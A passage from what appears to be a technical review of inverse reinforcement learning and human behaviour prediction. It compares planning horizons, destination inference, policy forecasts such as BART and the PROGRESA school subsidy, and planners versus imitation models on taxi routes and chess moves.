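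Neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level, although testing all the methods on the same trips probably makes these p-values too high. However, the receding-horizon method had an advantage because its horizon could be chosen from three options. The study found no significant improvement in how much of the driver's route the predictions covered. Its headline gains of 16% for driving and 24% for two-wheelers compare the whole system with the hand-tuned baseline, so they mostly reflect the learned reward and its size.

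The savings in computation are much clearer. A model with a horizon of 10 trained 70% faster than maximum entropy and had the highest accuracy of the horizons tested. Maximum entropy also had large spikes in its error during training, because its sum over ever longer routes grew out of control. A finite horizon H avoids this by limiting the number of steps in the sum.

The researchers suggest that H = 10 did best because people consider all the paths within some horizon and approximate beyond it. In their data, ten average segments cover about a kilometre, so this explanation is somewhat plausible. But a difference of 0.2 points is weak evidence about how people think.

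### How far people look ahead

Psychologists have tried to measure planning depth directly. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) point out that chess is too complex for good estimates of depth, while common laboratory tasks are so simple that nobody can plan very far in them. They used a game of intermediate difficulty, which van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) describe in an earlier version of the work. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers fitted a search model to people's moves. According to *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the 2023 study, players searched deeper as they became more skilled.

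Beginners seem to look far fewer moves ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 121 board games, almost all of them new to their participants. Their model looks one move ahead and scores each resulting position by how much it helps the player and hinders the opponent. In one experiment, 238 people judged from the rules alone how likely each side was to win. The one-step model explained 81% of the variation in their judgements, close to the researchers' estimated maximum of 82% for any model. A model of expert play that searches about five moves deep explained 65%. The one-step model also generally captured how beginners chose their moves.

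A model of a driver new to a city may need a shorter horizon than a model of a taxi driver. But a search depth measured in a board game doesn't translate into a number of road segments, and the measurement depends on how the model scores the positions where the search stops. A one-step search with a good score for each position can choose the same moves as a deep search with a crude score. Similarly, a driver who looks one street ahead but likes wide roads may take the same route as someone who plans the whole trip and knows that the wide roads lead to the interstate.

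An agent's choices can separate the two explanations only if different planning depths lead to different choices. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes puzzles designed for this. Participants traced a path through a grid on their phones to collect gems without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem works in some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, where the player has to plan up to eight gems ahead.

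Eye movements provide evidence of planning depth that doesn't depend on the person's choices. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* compares where people look before they move with the shortest paths through one, two, three or four goals, and takes the closest match as the person's planning depth. The four-in-a-row model also has some support of this kind. Oxford Talks' *Human planning in large state spaces* reports that it predicts moves in new positions, and also eye fixations and response times.

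Even one person may not always plan to a fixed depth. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* argues that people do well at hard planning problems partly by deciding when more thought is worth the effort. A model that uses the same H at every junction would not capture those decisions.

### Inferring an agent's computing budget

Instead of fixing the depth, the analyst can estimate it along with the reward. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) treats each agent as running a search that stops after an unknown amount of computation. A driver might know that two restaurants are equally close, yet fail to reach the better one when the route to it winds through one-way streets. A model that only adds noise to the restaurants' values predicts the same choice whether the route is simple or complicated.

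The method runs the search once and records the action probabilities after each extra step. It then averages them, weighting each depth by how often the agent is assumed to stop there, and adjusts the weights to fit the agent's observed choices. Because a deep search includes all the shallower ones, considering every depth takes no more computation than running the deepest search.

In mazes with five exits, the researchers simulated agents with search depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Their method predicted 44% of withheld actions, compared with 20% for a model with noise and unlimited search. The comparison favours their method because the agents followed the same search model the researchers fitted, and because the other model did worse than random guessing among four directions, which would be right 25% of the time.

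Human chess is a better test. A neural network trained to imitate people predicted 42.06% of their moves. Adding a search of fixed size raised this to 43.64%, and fitting separate budgets for players of different ratings raised it to 44.17%. The best existing alternative, which fits how widely players explore, reached 43.77%. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, so they seem to measure something real even though they barely improve the predictions. In a game where people described colours to each other, budgets fitted by player skill gave 84.0% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for the noise model. Budgets fitted by difficulty did slightly worse than the noise model.

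The researchers first learned how to score chess positions, then kept those scores fixed while fitting the players' budgets. This works when everyone wants to win. When drivers' preferences are unknown, the analyst still has to separate the effects of a short horizon on their behaviour from those of an unusual reward.

### A procedure for choosing the horizon

1. Find the longest delay that matters. If the forecast is about a bridge 50 steps away, list the horizons at which the bridge starts to affect the predicted first turn.
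2. Decide what lies beyond the horizon. If the agent has a distant destination, use the best path from there on instead of a reward of zero.
3. Fit the reward at several horizons, from one step to the whole trip. Score each on withheld trips, keeping every trip whole so that neighbouring steps don't end up in both sets. Include the agent's likely true horizon among the candidates.
4. Score separately the trips on which the horizons disagree, since rare events such as bridge closures barely affect the overall average.
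5. If several horizons score about the same, use outside evidence such as the agent's experience or time pressure. Without any, keep the forecasts from all of them and report the range.
6. Test the final choice on trips that played no part in choosing it, and repeat the comparison when much more data arrives.

When the horizon is too short, the model tends to predict early turns wrongly and improve only as the agent nears what it was planning for. The modelled driver may enter dead ends or wander without arriving. The fitted reward may also favour certain local streets with no visible appeal of their own, because they are proxies for something further along the route.

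A model with too long a horizon often fits the training trips much better than the withheld ones, and its reward weights often change a lot when the analyst leaves out a few trips. It may also predict detours earlier than the driver makes them, although this can also happen when the driver hasn't heard about a road closure. If the weights shift sharply whenever the horizon changes, the reward is probably compensating for a wrong horizon, and the analyst shouldn't rely on that reward for a new road network.

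## Forecasting hidden goals and behaviour after a change

The forecasts so far have mostly assumed that the analyst knows where the driver is going. A fitted reward can also help when the destination is unknown or the road network changes. For example, a phone app that warns drivers about jams often has to infer the destination from the first few turns, and a city that wants to close a bridge needs to predict what drivers will do under conditions that don't appear in any record.

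### Guessing the destination from part of a trip

Suppose a driver has gone from A to B and could be heading for any of several places. Ziebart and colleagues compute the probability of each place with Bayes' rule, which combines how likely the destination was beforehand (the *prior*) with how well it explains the path so far:

P(destination | path from A to B) ∝ P(destination) · Z(B → destination) / Z(A → destination)

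Z is the total weight of all routes between two points, which the backward pass already computes. The cost of the road from A to B is the same for every destination, so it cancels. The ratio is large when driving from A to B has brought the driver much closer to the destination.

Suppose a driver has gone from A to B at a cost of 5 units, and only one sensible route leads to each destination, so Z is exp(−cost). West is 12 units from A and East is 10, while both are 7 units from B. The whole trip through B therefore costs 12 units for either destination, which is no detour for West and a detour of 2 for East. The ratio of Z at B to Z at A is e⁵ for West and e³ for East, so the path is 7.4 times as probable for a driver heading for West. With equal priors, the probability of West is 88%. If East was four times as likely beforehand, the probability of West is 65%. A method that guessed the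 nearest destination could not choose between them, because B is equally far from both.

The result also depends on how consistent the driver is. At the commuter's fitted penalty of 0.482 per minute, a 2-unit detour takes about four minutes. For a more consistent driver, with weights twice as large, the same four minutes would count as 4 units, and the probability of West would be 98% with equal priors.

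To forecast the next turn, the analyst averages the chance of a left turn over the destinations, weighting each by its posterior probability. Suppose 90% of drivers heading for West and 30% of those heading for East turn left at the next junction. The forecast chance of a left turn is then 83% with equal priors and 69% with the prior that favours East.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on trips that ended in one of five places around Pittsburgh, with a prior estimated from the training trips. They reported accuracy only as a curve over the first 40% of the route, where it stays between 40% and 90%. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, but some of the improvement over that probably comes from the prior. In their illustrated example, a taxi drives west, which makes three eastern destinations very unlikely. The path does little to distinguish the other two, so their relative probabilities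 depend mostly on the prior.

*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, compares an IRL model with two other methods by measuring the distance in kilometres between the predicted and true destinations. One method, Predestination, assumes that drivers care only about travel time and learns how efficient they are. The other, a Markov model, learns turning probabilities for each destination. The IRL model and Predestination both did significantly better than the Markov model. The IRL model was somewhat better than Predestination after 10% to 30% of the trip and again at 90%. So the assumption that drivers make progress towards a goal seems to matter more here than the exact reward.

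These results are harder to use in a live system than they look, because nobody knows what share of a trip is complete until it ends. An app can count the four turns a driver has made, but it can't determine whether they are 10% or 40% of the trip.

### People walking through a scene

*Activity Forecasting* (Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues, 2012) applied inverse reinforcement learning to 92 videos from two outdoor scenes, in which people walked to a car, left one, or crossed the scene. The team divided the ground into cells and used an image-labelling program to estimate whether each cell was pavement, grass, car, building or one of five other types. The reward is a weighted sum of these estimates, the distances to such objects, and a constant for travel time. Because cameras record people's positions imperfectly, the model also learns how much weight to give the tracking software's output.

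The possible goals were points around the edge of the scene or around the parked cars, and running a backward pass from each would be slow. When each action has only one outcome, the analyst can swap the start and the goal, so one pass from the start gives Z for every goal.

In the first test, the team gave the model both the start and the goal. Its average log loss per step was 1.59, which means it typically gave the move the person made a probability of 20%. A model that looked only at the features of neighbouring cells scored 1.94, or 14%. A table of past moves at each location scored 2.15, or 12%, barely better than picking one of nine moves at random. Neither of these two models uses the destination, so part of the first model's advantage comes from knowing where the person was going.

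When the team hid the destination, the average distance between the forecast and the real path came close to its minimum after about 30% of the walk, for most types of activity. They also trained the model in one scene and tested it in the other:

| Trained on | Average error in scene A | Average error in scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Scene A (56 videos) | 9.9 pixels | 7.5 pixels |
| Scene B (36 videos) | 10.4 pixels | 9.0 pixels |

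The weights learned from scene A did better in scene B than the weights learned from scene B itself. Kitani and colleagues think this is because scene A had more training data. Both scenes show the same three activities, though, so the result is only modest evidence that the weights would work in a setting such as a shopping centre.

Rhinehart and Kitani (2017), in *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to video from a camera the person wears. Their method keeps learning as new video arrives, and it forecasts both where the person will go and what they will do, such as pick up an object.

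### How people infer goals

People also guess where others are going, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether they do it in a similar way. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a 17 by 9 grid towards one of three marked goals. A wall blocked part of the grid, and in some versions it had a gap. The animation paused at various points so that participants could rate how likely each goal was.

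Participants' ratings depended on the route the dot did not take. When the dot could have reached goal B faster through the gap but went round the wall, participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the dot's latest moves fitted both goals equally well. A rule based only on the latest move gives A and B about the same rating.

In the second experiment, another 16 people judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point on a path they had seen. In the third, 23 people watched up to four paths and then judged which of two routes the same dot would take from a new starting point. The table shows the correlation between each model's answers and people's judgements.

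| Assumption about the dot | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| There may be a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best planner, because most of the paths pointed clearly to one goal. The rule's errors came from the few cases that Baker and colleagues had designed to tell the models apart.

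The third experiment comes closest to forecasting. When the dot kept passing through the same out-of-the-way square, people expected it to go there again. The model with changing goals interprets each detour as a change of goal, so it predicts more arbitrary changes. The model with one fixed goal always predicts the direct route. An analyst who sees a van make the same detour every day should add that stop to the model of the driver's goals, but a single detour is better explained as a mistake or a change of plan.

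High correlations in these experiments mean only that the models' answers match people's. The researchers drew the dot's paths, so the dot had no goal of its own against which to check either set of answers.

### Letting a language model propose the goals

In all of this work, the analyst lists the possible goals in advance. This is easy when a taxi has five possible destinations, but not when a person is tidying a kitchen and might be putting utensils in a pot, sorting them by size or clearing the table.

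*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to propose the candidates. Given one to three demonstrations, the model writes short programs that each describe a possible intention, such as finding all the utensils in a scene, sorting them by size and standing each one upright in the pot. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstrated movements would be if that were the aim. Vague programs score badly because an aim that permits almost any behaviour doesn't make the observed behaviour especially likely. The model uses the scores to propose better programs, and the robot eventually carries out the best one in a new scene.

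Zandonati and colleagues report that scoring intentions in this way raised the success rate by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 points with three, compared with methods that used the language model and a planner without this scoring. The result shows that the robot could often complete the intended task, but it does not measure how well the method predicts what a person will do next.

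A language model can score candidate hypotheses in place of a planner. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) use a language model both to propose the hypotheses and to estimate how likely each action would be under each of them. The method then applies Bayes' rule using ordinary arithmetic. In one test, an agent walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and goes back to a Chinese one. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the method assigned a probability of 48% to the correct hypothesis, that the agent likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave that hypothesis 1.2%, less than the 5% it would get from an even split between the 20 hypotheses.

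On 300 questions about people searching for objects in a flat, the method answered 67.5% correctly. An earlier system with a symbolic planner scored 61.7%, and humans scored 74.0%. But the earlier system did much better on questions where the person searching had a false belief, scoring 68.0% against the method's 46.6%. The two systems used different language models, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the planner.

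Bayes' rule only compares the candidates on the list, however the analyst scores them. Suppose the driver's path is a detour of 6 units for West and 8 for East. With equal priors, West still gets 88%, as before, although the driver is probably going somewhere else. The analyst should also check how probable the path is under the best candidate, and add new candidates if that probability is much lower than for ordinary trips.

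### Why a rule fitted to the past can fail

An inferred goal can help to predict an agent's behaviour in a changed environment. *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, uses inferred goals to predict what an agent will do when the obstacles around it change. Infants seem to make similar predictions. According to studies the paper reviews, babies between six and twelve months old expect a moving shape to keep heading for the same goal by the most efficient path when its surroundings change.

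A record of actions alone can mislead when circumstances change. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), and economists now call it the *Lucas critique*. People choose their actions partly in response to the policy in force, so a statistical pattern in their behaviour may disappear when the policy changes. An economist who relies on the old pattern will then mispredict the new policy's effects.

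The same thing can happen with a motorway sign that warns of jams. Suppose the sign lights up only for serious jams, which delay drivers by 15 minutes on average, and leaving the motorway adds 6 minutes. If drivers have the commuter's penalty of 0.482 per minute, 99% of them leave when the sign lights up. The city then changes the sign to light up for any delay, and the average delay falls to 4 minutes. A model that has learned "drivers leave when the sign lights up" still predicts 99%, but once drivers have learned what the sign now means, only 28% should leave.

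A fitted reward predicts behaviour after the change only if it describes something the new policy does not alter. The dislike of delay probably qualifies. A model fitted with a reward for obeying signs would fail just as badly as the simple rule. Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, say that a cost built from features of the surroundings generalises to physical changes and to different places. This holds only to the extent that the features capture people's real reasons for choosing a path.

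### A railway that had not opened yet

Economists have tested such forecasts against real changes. In the early 1970s, before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco area, Daniel McFadden and his colleagues surveyed commuters and fitted a model of how they chose between driving alone, sharing a car and taking the bus. The model has the same form as the path rule, applied to a single choice, with features such as cost and travel time. The group then used BART's costs and travel times to predict the share of commuters who would take it, with weights estimated only from choices people made before BART was available.

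The model predicted that 6.3% of commuters would use BART, and 6.2% did, according to the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* by Kenneth Train, who worked on the project. The official forecast was 15%, McFadden says in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*. He adds that his group was lucky to come so close, given the statistical uncertainty in its forecasts.

Other parts of the forecast were less accurate. The model predicted that 55.8% of commuters would drive alone, but 59.9% did, an error equal to about two thirds of BART's share. It also predicted twelve times too many people walking to BART stations. The 6.3% and 6.2% figures exclude these walkers and count only people who reached the stations by car or bus. Train explains that walking to a BART station differed from walking to a bus stop because of the neighbourhoods around the stations. The weight for walking was therefore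 wrong for BART, even though the feature had the same name.

BART tests whether weights carry over to a new option, but it provides little evidence about planning ahead because the model treats the commute as one choice.

### A school subsidy in Mexico

In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin tested a model of parents who decide each year whether their children go to school and whether to have another child, taking later years into account. The subsidy programme, PROGRESA, paid poor rural families whose children attended school, and the government chose at random which villages would get it first. Todd and Wolpin fitted the model to families who were not receiving the subsidy and used it to predict the programme's effects.

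An analyst can learn the effect of a school subsidy from families who never had one, because children who go to school give up wages, and those wages vary. Suppose a family has an income of 1,000 pesos, a child who could earn 300, and a subsidy of 100 for attending school. It has 1,300 pesos if the child works and 1,100 if the child goes to school. A family without a subsidy, with an income of 1,100 and a child who could earn 200, has the same two totals. If money is all that differs between the families, the second family's choice shows what the first would do. In a model that covers many years, the analyst also has to make the families' future prospects comparable.

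Todd and Wolpin report that the predicted effects tracked those in the randomised experiment. This is stronger evidence for the approach than a good fit to past behaviour, but predictions can track results without matching them closely. The experiment's estimates for children of a particular age and sex are also uncertain, so it could not reveal small errors in the model. Todd and Wolpin also used the model to design a different schedule of payments, which they predicted would increase schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment did not test that schedule, so the model's success with the actual subsidy supports this prediction only indirectly.

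### What has to stay the same

This kind of forecast works only if the agent's weights and way of choosing stay the same after the change. The old features must also describe the new situation, which they failed to do for walking to BART. If the change is far outside the record, such as a 20-dollar toll in a city where tolls never exceeded 2 dollars, the analyst relies on the assumed shape of the reward rather than on data.

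The model has to allow for what drivers know, as it does when a bridge has closed and they haven't heard about it. In the motorway example, a forecast for the first week should use drivers' old beliefs about the sign, and a forecast for the following year should probably use their new ones.

Other people's reactions can change the situation too. If a bridge closes and every driver moves to the motorway crossing, that crossing may take 40 minutes instead of 26, and some drivers will then prefer a third route. The analyst has to forecast the routes, compute the resulting travel times, and repeat until the forecast routes stop changing.

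The prior over destinations is itself fitted to past behaviour, so the Lucas critique applies to it too. When the bridge closes, some people who used to shop across the river will shop on their own side. A model that holds destinations fixed will wrongly predict that they take long detours to their old shops.

### Testing the forecast on past changes

The best available test is usually to forecast behaviour after a change that has already happened. The analyst finds a past road closure, new toll or new transit line, fits the model only to data from before it, and forecasts the period after it. The forecast should use only what somebody could have known at the time. Rerunning the forecast with the actual travel times shows how much of the error came from the traffic forecast and how much from the model of the driver.

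The score should measure how much of the change the model predicted. If a toll reduces a bridge's share of trips from 40% to 30% and the model predicted a fall to 32%, it got 8 of the 10 percentage points right. A score averaged over all trips in the city would hide this, since most of them don't go near the bridge.

Something else may have changed at the same time, such as the price of fuel. Choosing at random who is affected, as in Mexico, deals with this best. Otherwise, the analyst can compare the affected drivers with similar drivers elsewhere. Scoring each week separately also helps. If the error shrinks over the first few weeks, drivers were probably still learning about the change, whereas an error that persists suggests that the weights, the features or the destinations are wrong. One successful forecast may be luck, as McFadden said of his own, so the analyst should repeat the test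 on several changes, including at least one of the same kind as the one to be forecast.

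## Which approach predicts choices better

Ziebart and colleagues compared their 2008 taxi model only with other planners, so their results can't show whether a planner predicts drivers better than a direct learner does. Follow-up work on the same taxi data included direct learners, as did later studies of other drivers, chess players and people moving around a simulated grid. Planners have mostly done better at predicting drivers, while direct learners have done better at predicting chess players.

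### Taxi turns and a table of past turns

A *Markov model* of driving predicts the most common turn among earlier decisions at the same intersection that match the current one in some respect, such as the last road driven or the destination. Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues (2009) compared such a model with several planners in *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning*, using more than 55,000 withheld turns by the Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The planners were given each trip's destination.

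| Model | Turns predicted correctly | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% | −0.781 |
| Markov model | 86.2% | −0.319 |
| Planner with the action rule | 89.9% | −0.294 |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 91.0% | −0.240 |
| Hybrid of planner and direct learner | 91.9% | −0.226 |

The gap between 86.2% and 91.0% accuracy per decision grows over a trip. If errors are independent and a trip contains ten real decisions, the Markov model predicts all ten correctly 23% of the time and the maximum entropy model 39% of the time.

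In the group's earlier tests, adding the destination to the Markov model made it less accurate, although the extra information should have helped. Accuracy was 85.8% with one destination cell covering the whole map, which gives no information about the destination. It fell to 59.3% with four million cells, because hardly any past trips matched both the intersection and the exact destination. Ziebart and colleagues had predicted this shortage of data.

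The difference was larger for whole routes. The Markov model, which learned directly from drivers' choices, matched about 62% of the distance they covered. Predicting the fastest route matched 72.5%, even though that method learned nothing from the drivers. Maximum entropy matched 82.6%.

However, a Markov model is about the weakest direct learner an analyst could choose. It is a table of counts that doesn't use road features, so a hundred left turns onto fast roads at one junction don't affect its forecast at the next. These results show that a planner beats a Markov model on a large road network, but not that it beats a neural network, which can share what it learns between junctions.

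### Adding habits to a planner

The hybrid in the table is an attempt to combine both approaches in one forecast. The planner's state contains only the current road, so it can't account for the fact that a driver is unlikely to go back to a junction they have just passed. The analyst could add recent roads to the state, but Ratliff and colleagues calculate that this would raise the number of states from about 316,000 with one road to 23 million with five.

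They instead left the planner's state alone and added a second score for each turn:

P(a | o) ∝ exp( D(o, a) + Q*(s, a) )

Q* is the planner's value for the turn, as in the action rule. D is a direct learner's score, computed as a weighted sum of features of o. Here o is everything the model observes, including the trip so far. Training fits the weights in both Q* and D to the drivers' turns. For the taxis, D's two features were whether the driver had already used the road on this trip and whether the road led to an intersection the driver had already passed.

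Suppose the planner alone gives a left turn a 70% probability and a right turn 30%, but the left turn leads back to a junction the driver passed two minutes ago. If D divides the odds of such turns by ten, the probability of the left turn drops to 19%.

Adding these two features raised the action-rule planner's accuracy from 89.9% to 91.9%. With a simpler reward that had no separate cost for each road, accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.8%. Both gains were statistically significant. The hybrid beat maximum entropy by only 0.9 points, and better information mattered more than either method. In the group's earlier tests, giving the maximum entropy model the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports raised its accuracy from 91.0% to 93.2%, which is higher than the hybrid's.

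Ratliff and colleagues also tried the hybrid on people walking through an office. Here D measured how sharply each step changed the person's direction, since people tend to keep walking the way they are going. The hybrid fitted withheld walks better than the planner alone, but the test used only 20 walks for training and 20 for validation.

### Neural networks on Shanghai's streets

In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) compared IRL with a fairer baseline. They used 24,470 taxi trips from six days in part of Shanghai, on a network of 712 road segments. They dropped trips of fewer than 15 segments because about 80% of those followed the shortest path and the models hardly differed on them.

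Their direct learner was a neural network trained to predict the next turn. Their IRL method was adversarial. One network generates routes, while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones and learns a reward in the process. They also tested GAIL, which trains in a similar way but doesn't recover a reward, and two older kinds of model from transport economics. One, *recursive logit*, closely resembles maximum entropy IRL with a reward that is a weighted sum of features.

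IRL did best on every measure, whether trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trips. But the direct network and GAIL also clearly outperformed the older models, including recursive logit. So a flexible direct learner beat a planner with a simple reward, the reverse of the Pittsburgh result. In predicting the traffic on each road, the direct network was a close second to IRL.

On destinations that never appeared in training, the direct network did much worse than the other models with 100 or 1,000 training trips, but about as well as IRL with 10,000. This is the clearest evidence in this literature that IRL's advantage over a modern direct learner depends on the amount of training data, because the city, the features and the test stayed the same.

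For every road segment, Zhao and Liang computed the shortest path to the destination and gave the networks its length, its number of turns and the types of road along it. This route finding did much of the planning, so the direct network didn't have to learn to plan. Its inputs describe the whole remaining trip, although Zhao and Liang write that it considers only the immediate return. The IRL method depended on the same inputs. Without them, its simulated drivers often went round in loops and never arrived.

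The IRL method also predicts with the route-generating network it trained, instead of solving the decision problem again for each trip. Its success is evidence that learning a reward helps train a better policy, but weaker evidence about whether replanning with that reward improves a forecast.

Zhao and Liang's similarity measure was also lenient. When several drivers had made the same trip, it counted only the closest match between the predicted route and the real ones, so a model could score well by predicting a route that only one driver took. IRL also scored best on the log probability of the real routes, which doesn't have this problem.

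For the 50 drivers with the most trips, adding a learned description of each driver improved predictions a little, raising the average log probability of the real route from −4.21 to −3.87. If the logarithms are natural, the model typically gave the real route about 1.4 times the probability it gave without the description.

### Chess, where imitation does well

The best predictors of human chess moves start from imitation, although chess looks like a good case for a planner. Players have to think about consequences many moves away, and the analyst doesn't have to infer the reward because both players want to win. Chess engines also search for winning moves better than any human.

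The best-known of them is Maia, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020. It has the same architecture as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, but they trained Maia only on human games and removed the search, so it predicts each move in a single pass. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of teams of chess programs, Maia matches over 50% of human moves, more than other engines, in a game that averages more than 30 available moves per turn.

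An engine is poor at predicting people's mistakes. If a player overlooks a winning sacrifice, the engine still predicts it. Adding random noise to the engine's choices doesn't fix this, because people's mistakes follow patterns. *Modeling the Centaur* checked Maia for several known human biases and found most of them. Compared with Leela, an engine built to win, Maia favoured captures and checks over quieter moves. But it didn't show the supposed human reluctance to move pieces backwards. A planner would need a separate assumption for each of these patterns, while a direct learner learns them from the games.

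Chess also suits direct learning because the rules and the goal never change, the board shows nearly everything that matters, and online servers store enormous numbers of games. By contrast, the Markov model in Pittsburgh predicted less well because every trip had a new goal and there were few examples of each goal.

### Strong players, weak players and individuals

The original Maia was a set of networks, each trained on players in one rating band, and each predicted best for players near its own level. Its successor, Maia-2, is a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and can give different predictions for the same position depending on the category. A planner could get a similar effect by searching less deeply for weaker players, but Maia-2 learns the differences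 between players and doesn't require those differences to come from search depth.

The weakest and strongest players are harder to predict, at least for simpler models. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) trained separate models for seven skill groups, using statistics of short move sequences. Accuracy dropped most for novices and experts, whose moves differed from intermediate play. The system also tried to identify a player's group from the first 16 half-moves (eight moves by each side) and was right up to 31.7% of the time, compared with 14% for a random guess. An analyst who doesn't know a player's rating therefore can't reliably infer it from the opening.

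Predicting a particular person takes far more data than predicting a typical player. *Matilda* (2026) summarises earlier work in which retraining Maia on one player's games raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but needed at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, the ordinary Maia was often better. A newer method, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games because it starts from the most similar players it has already modelled and adjusts from there.

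*Matilda* calls Maia-3, released in 2026, the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. The test in *Chessformer* (2026), the paper that introduced Maia-3, leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which makes it harder and more informative because a model could memorise those moves. It also leaves out everything after a player first has less than 30 seconds left, which makes it easier and means the scores don't apply to rushed moves.

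*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) criticizes Maia, an imitation model, for not explicitly modelling how players think, and claims a 25% improvement from representing their behaviour differently. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) questions the usual practice of scoring models by how many moves they match, because this ignores the natural variation in human choices. If players in some position choose one move 55% of the time and another 45% of the time, a model that always predicts the first move scores as well as one that estimates both percentages correctly.

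A model that predicts 50% of chess moves also can't reliably predict a whole game, because errors add up as they do on taxi routes. If the errors were independent, the model would predict ten moves in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. In chess, direct learning can predict the next step of a long plan, which is easier than predicting the whole plan.

### Searching from a human starting point

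Imitation and search can also work together. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, let a program search for good moves but penalised it for departing from what an imitation network expects people to do. The penalty is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For a single decision, the best trade-off between value and penalty is

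P(a) ∝ P_imitation(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

Q is the value that the search gives the move, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the imitation network gives two moves 60% and 40%, and the search finds that the less popular one wins 10 percentage points more often. That move's probability rises to only 42% with λ = 1, but to 64% with λ = 0.1. As λ approaches zero, the program plays the move with the highest value.

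Taking the logarithm of the imitation probability turns this into the taxi hybrid's formula, which adds a direct score to a planner's value. The main difference is that Ratliff and colleagues started with a good planner and added a few habits, while Jacob, Wu and colleagues started with a good imitator and added some planning.

They report that in both chess and Go, combining imitation with search predicted human moves better than imitation alone and also played better. The improvement in prediction seems small. In the earlier study of computing budgets, adding a fixed amount of search to an imitation network raised its accuracy on human chess moves by only 1.6 percentage points. *Matilda* takes a similar approach, starting with Maia-3's predictions and using search to model how strong players and individuals depart from them.

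The best value of λ should depend on the player. Someone who calculates carefully needs a weaker penalty than someone who moves on instinct. An analyst can choose λ by testing several values on held-out games.

### Predicting people who follow a script

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third approach, which is to learn a short computer program rather than a policy or a goal. Its system, ROTE, shows a language model the first part of an agent's path and asks for Python programs that could have produced that path (30 programs in the main experiments). ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to weight each program by how well it predicts the moves so far. The forecast is a weighted vote of the programs.

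The main test used a small grid with walls and coloured blocks, where an agent could move in four directions, stay still or pick up and drop blocks. The researchers wrote ten scripts for the agent. Some were routines, such as walking left to one wall and then right to the other. Others used a route planner to pursue a goal, such as carrying a green block to a corner. In another version, ten people acted out the scripts from a description. The models watched an agent for 20 steps and then predicted the next ten.

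| Method | Scripted agents | People acting out the scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Programs (ROTE) | 52.2% | 32.9% |
| Asking a language model for the next action | 34.0% | 17.6% |
| Inverse planning with a language model | 20.2% | 15.6% |

The numbers are for the best of three language models in each case. Jha and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate the agents directly, using 900 recordings of the same ten scripts. ROTE predicted significantly better than this network for both scripted agents and people, even though ROTE used only the current path.

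The results for inverse planning deserve little weight. A random guess among six actions is right 17% of the time, and the inverse planner did slightly worse than that when predicting people. It scored zero for two of the three language models. This suggests that the implementation failed, and it doesn't show that an analyst with a working planner and a sensible list of goals would do badly.

The human data also favour programs, because the researchers had asked these people to follow scripts. People running errands might behave quite differently.

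Jha and colleagues then moved the scripted agents to a new grid and asked for ten more predictions without letting ROTE write new programs. ROTE's accuracy fell, but it still beat every other method. A rule such as "turn round at the wall" works in a room of any size, but a network that has learned to turn at particular places may fail when the wall moves.

In a separate household simulator, the task was to predict which tool a language-model agent would use next while doing chores. ROTE was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for asking a language model directly and 5.0% for inverse planning. Predicting the tool is easier than predicting the whole action, which also includes the object the agent uses it on.

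Another 25 people tried to predict the players' moves on the grid, and their overall accuracy was similar to ROTE's. ROTE did better on repetitive patterns, such as walking in an L shape, but people did much better when the player was pursuing a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and also on a clockwise patrol. People had the advantage of having seen three earlier examples of each player's behaviour.

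### Why a goal is a poor description of a habit

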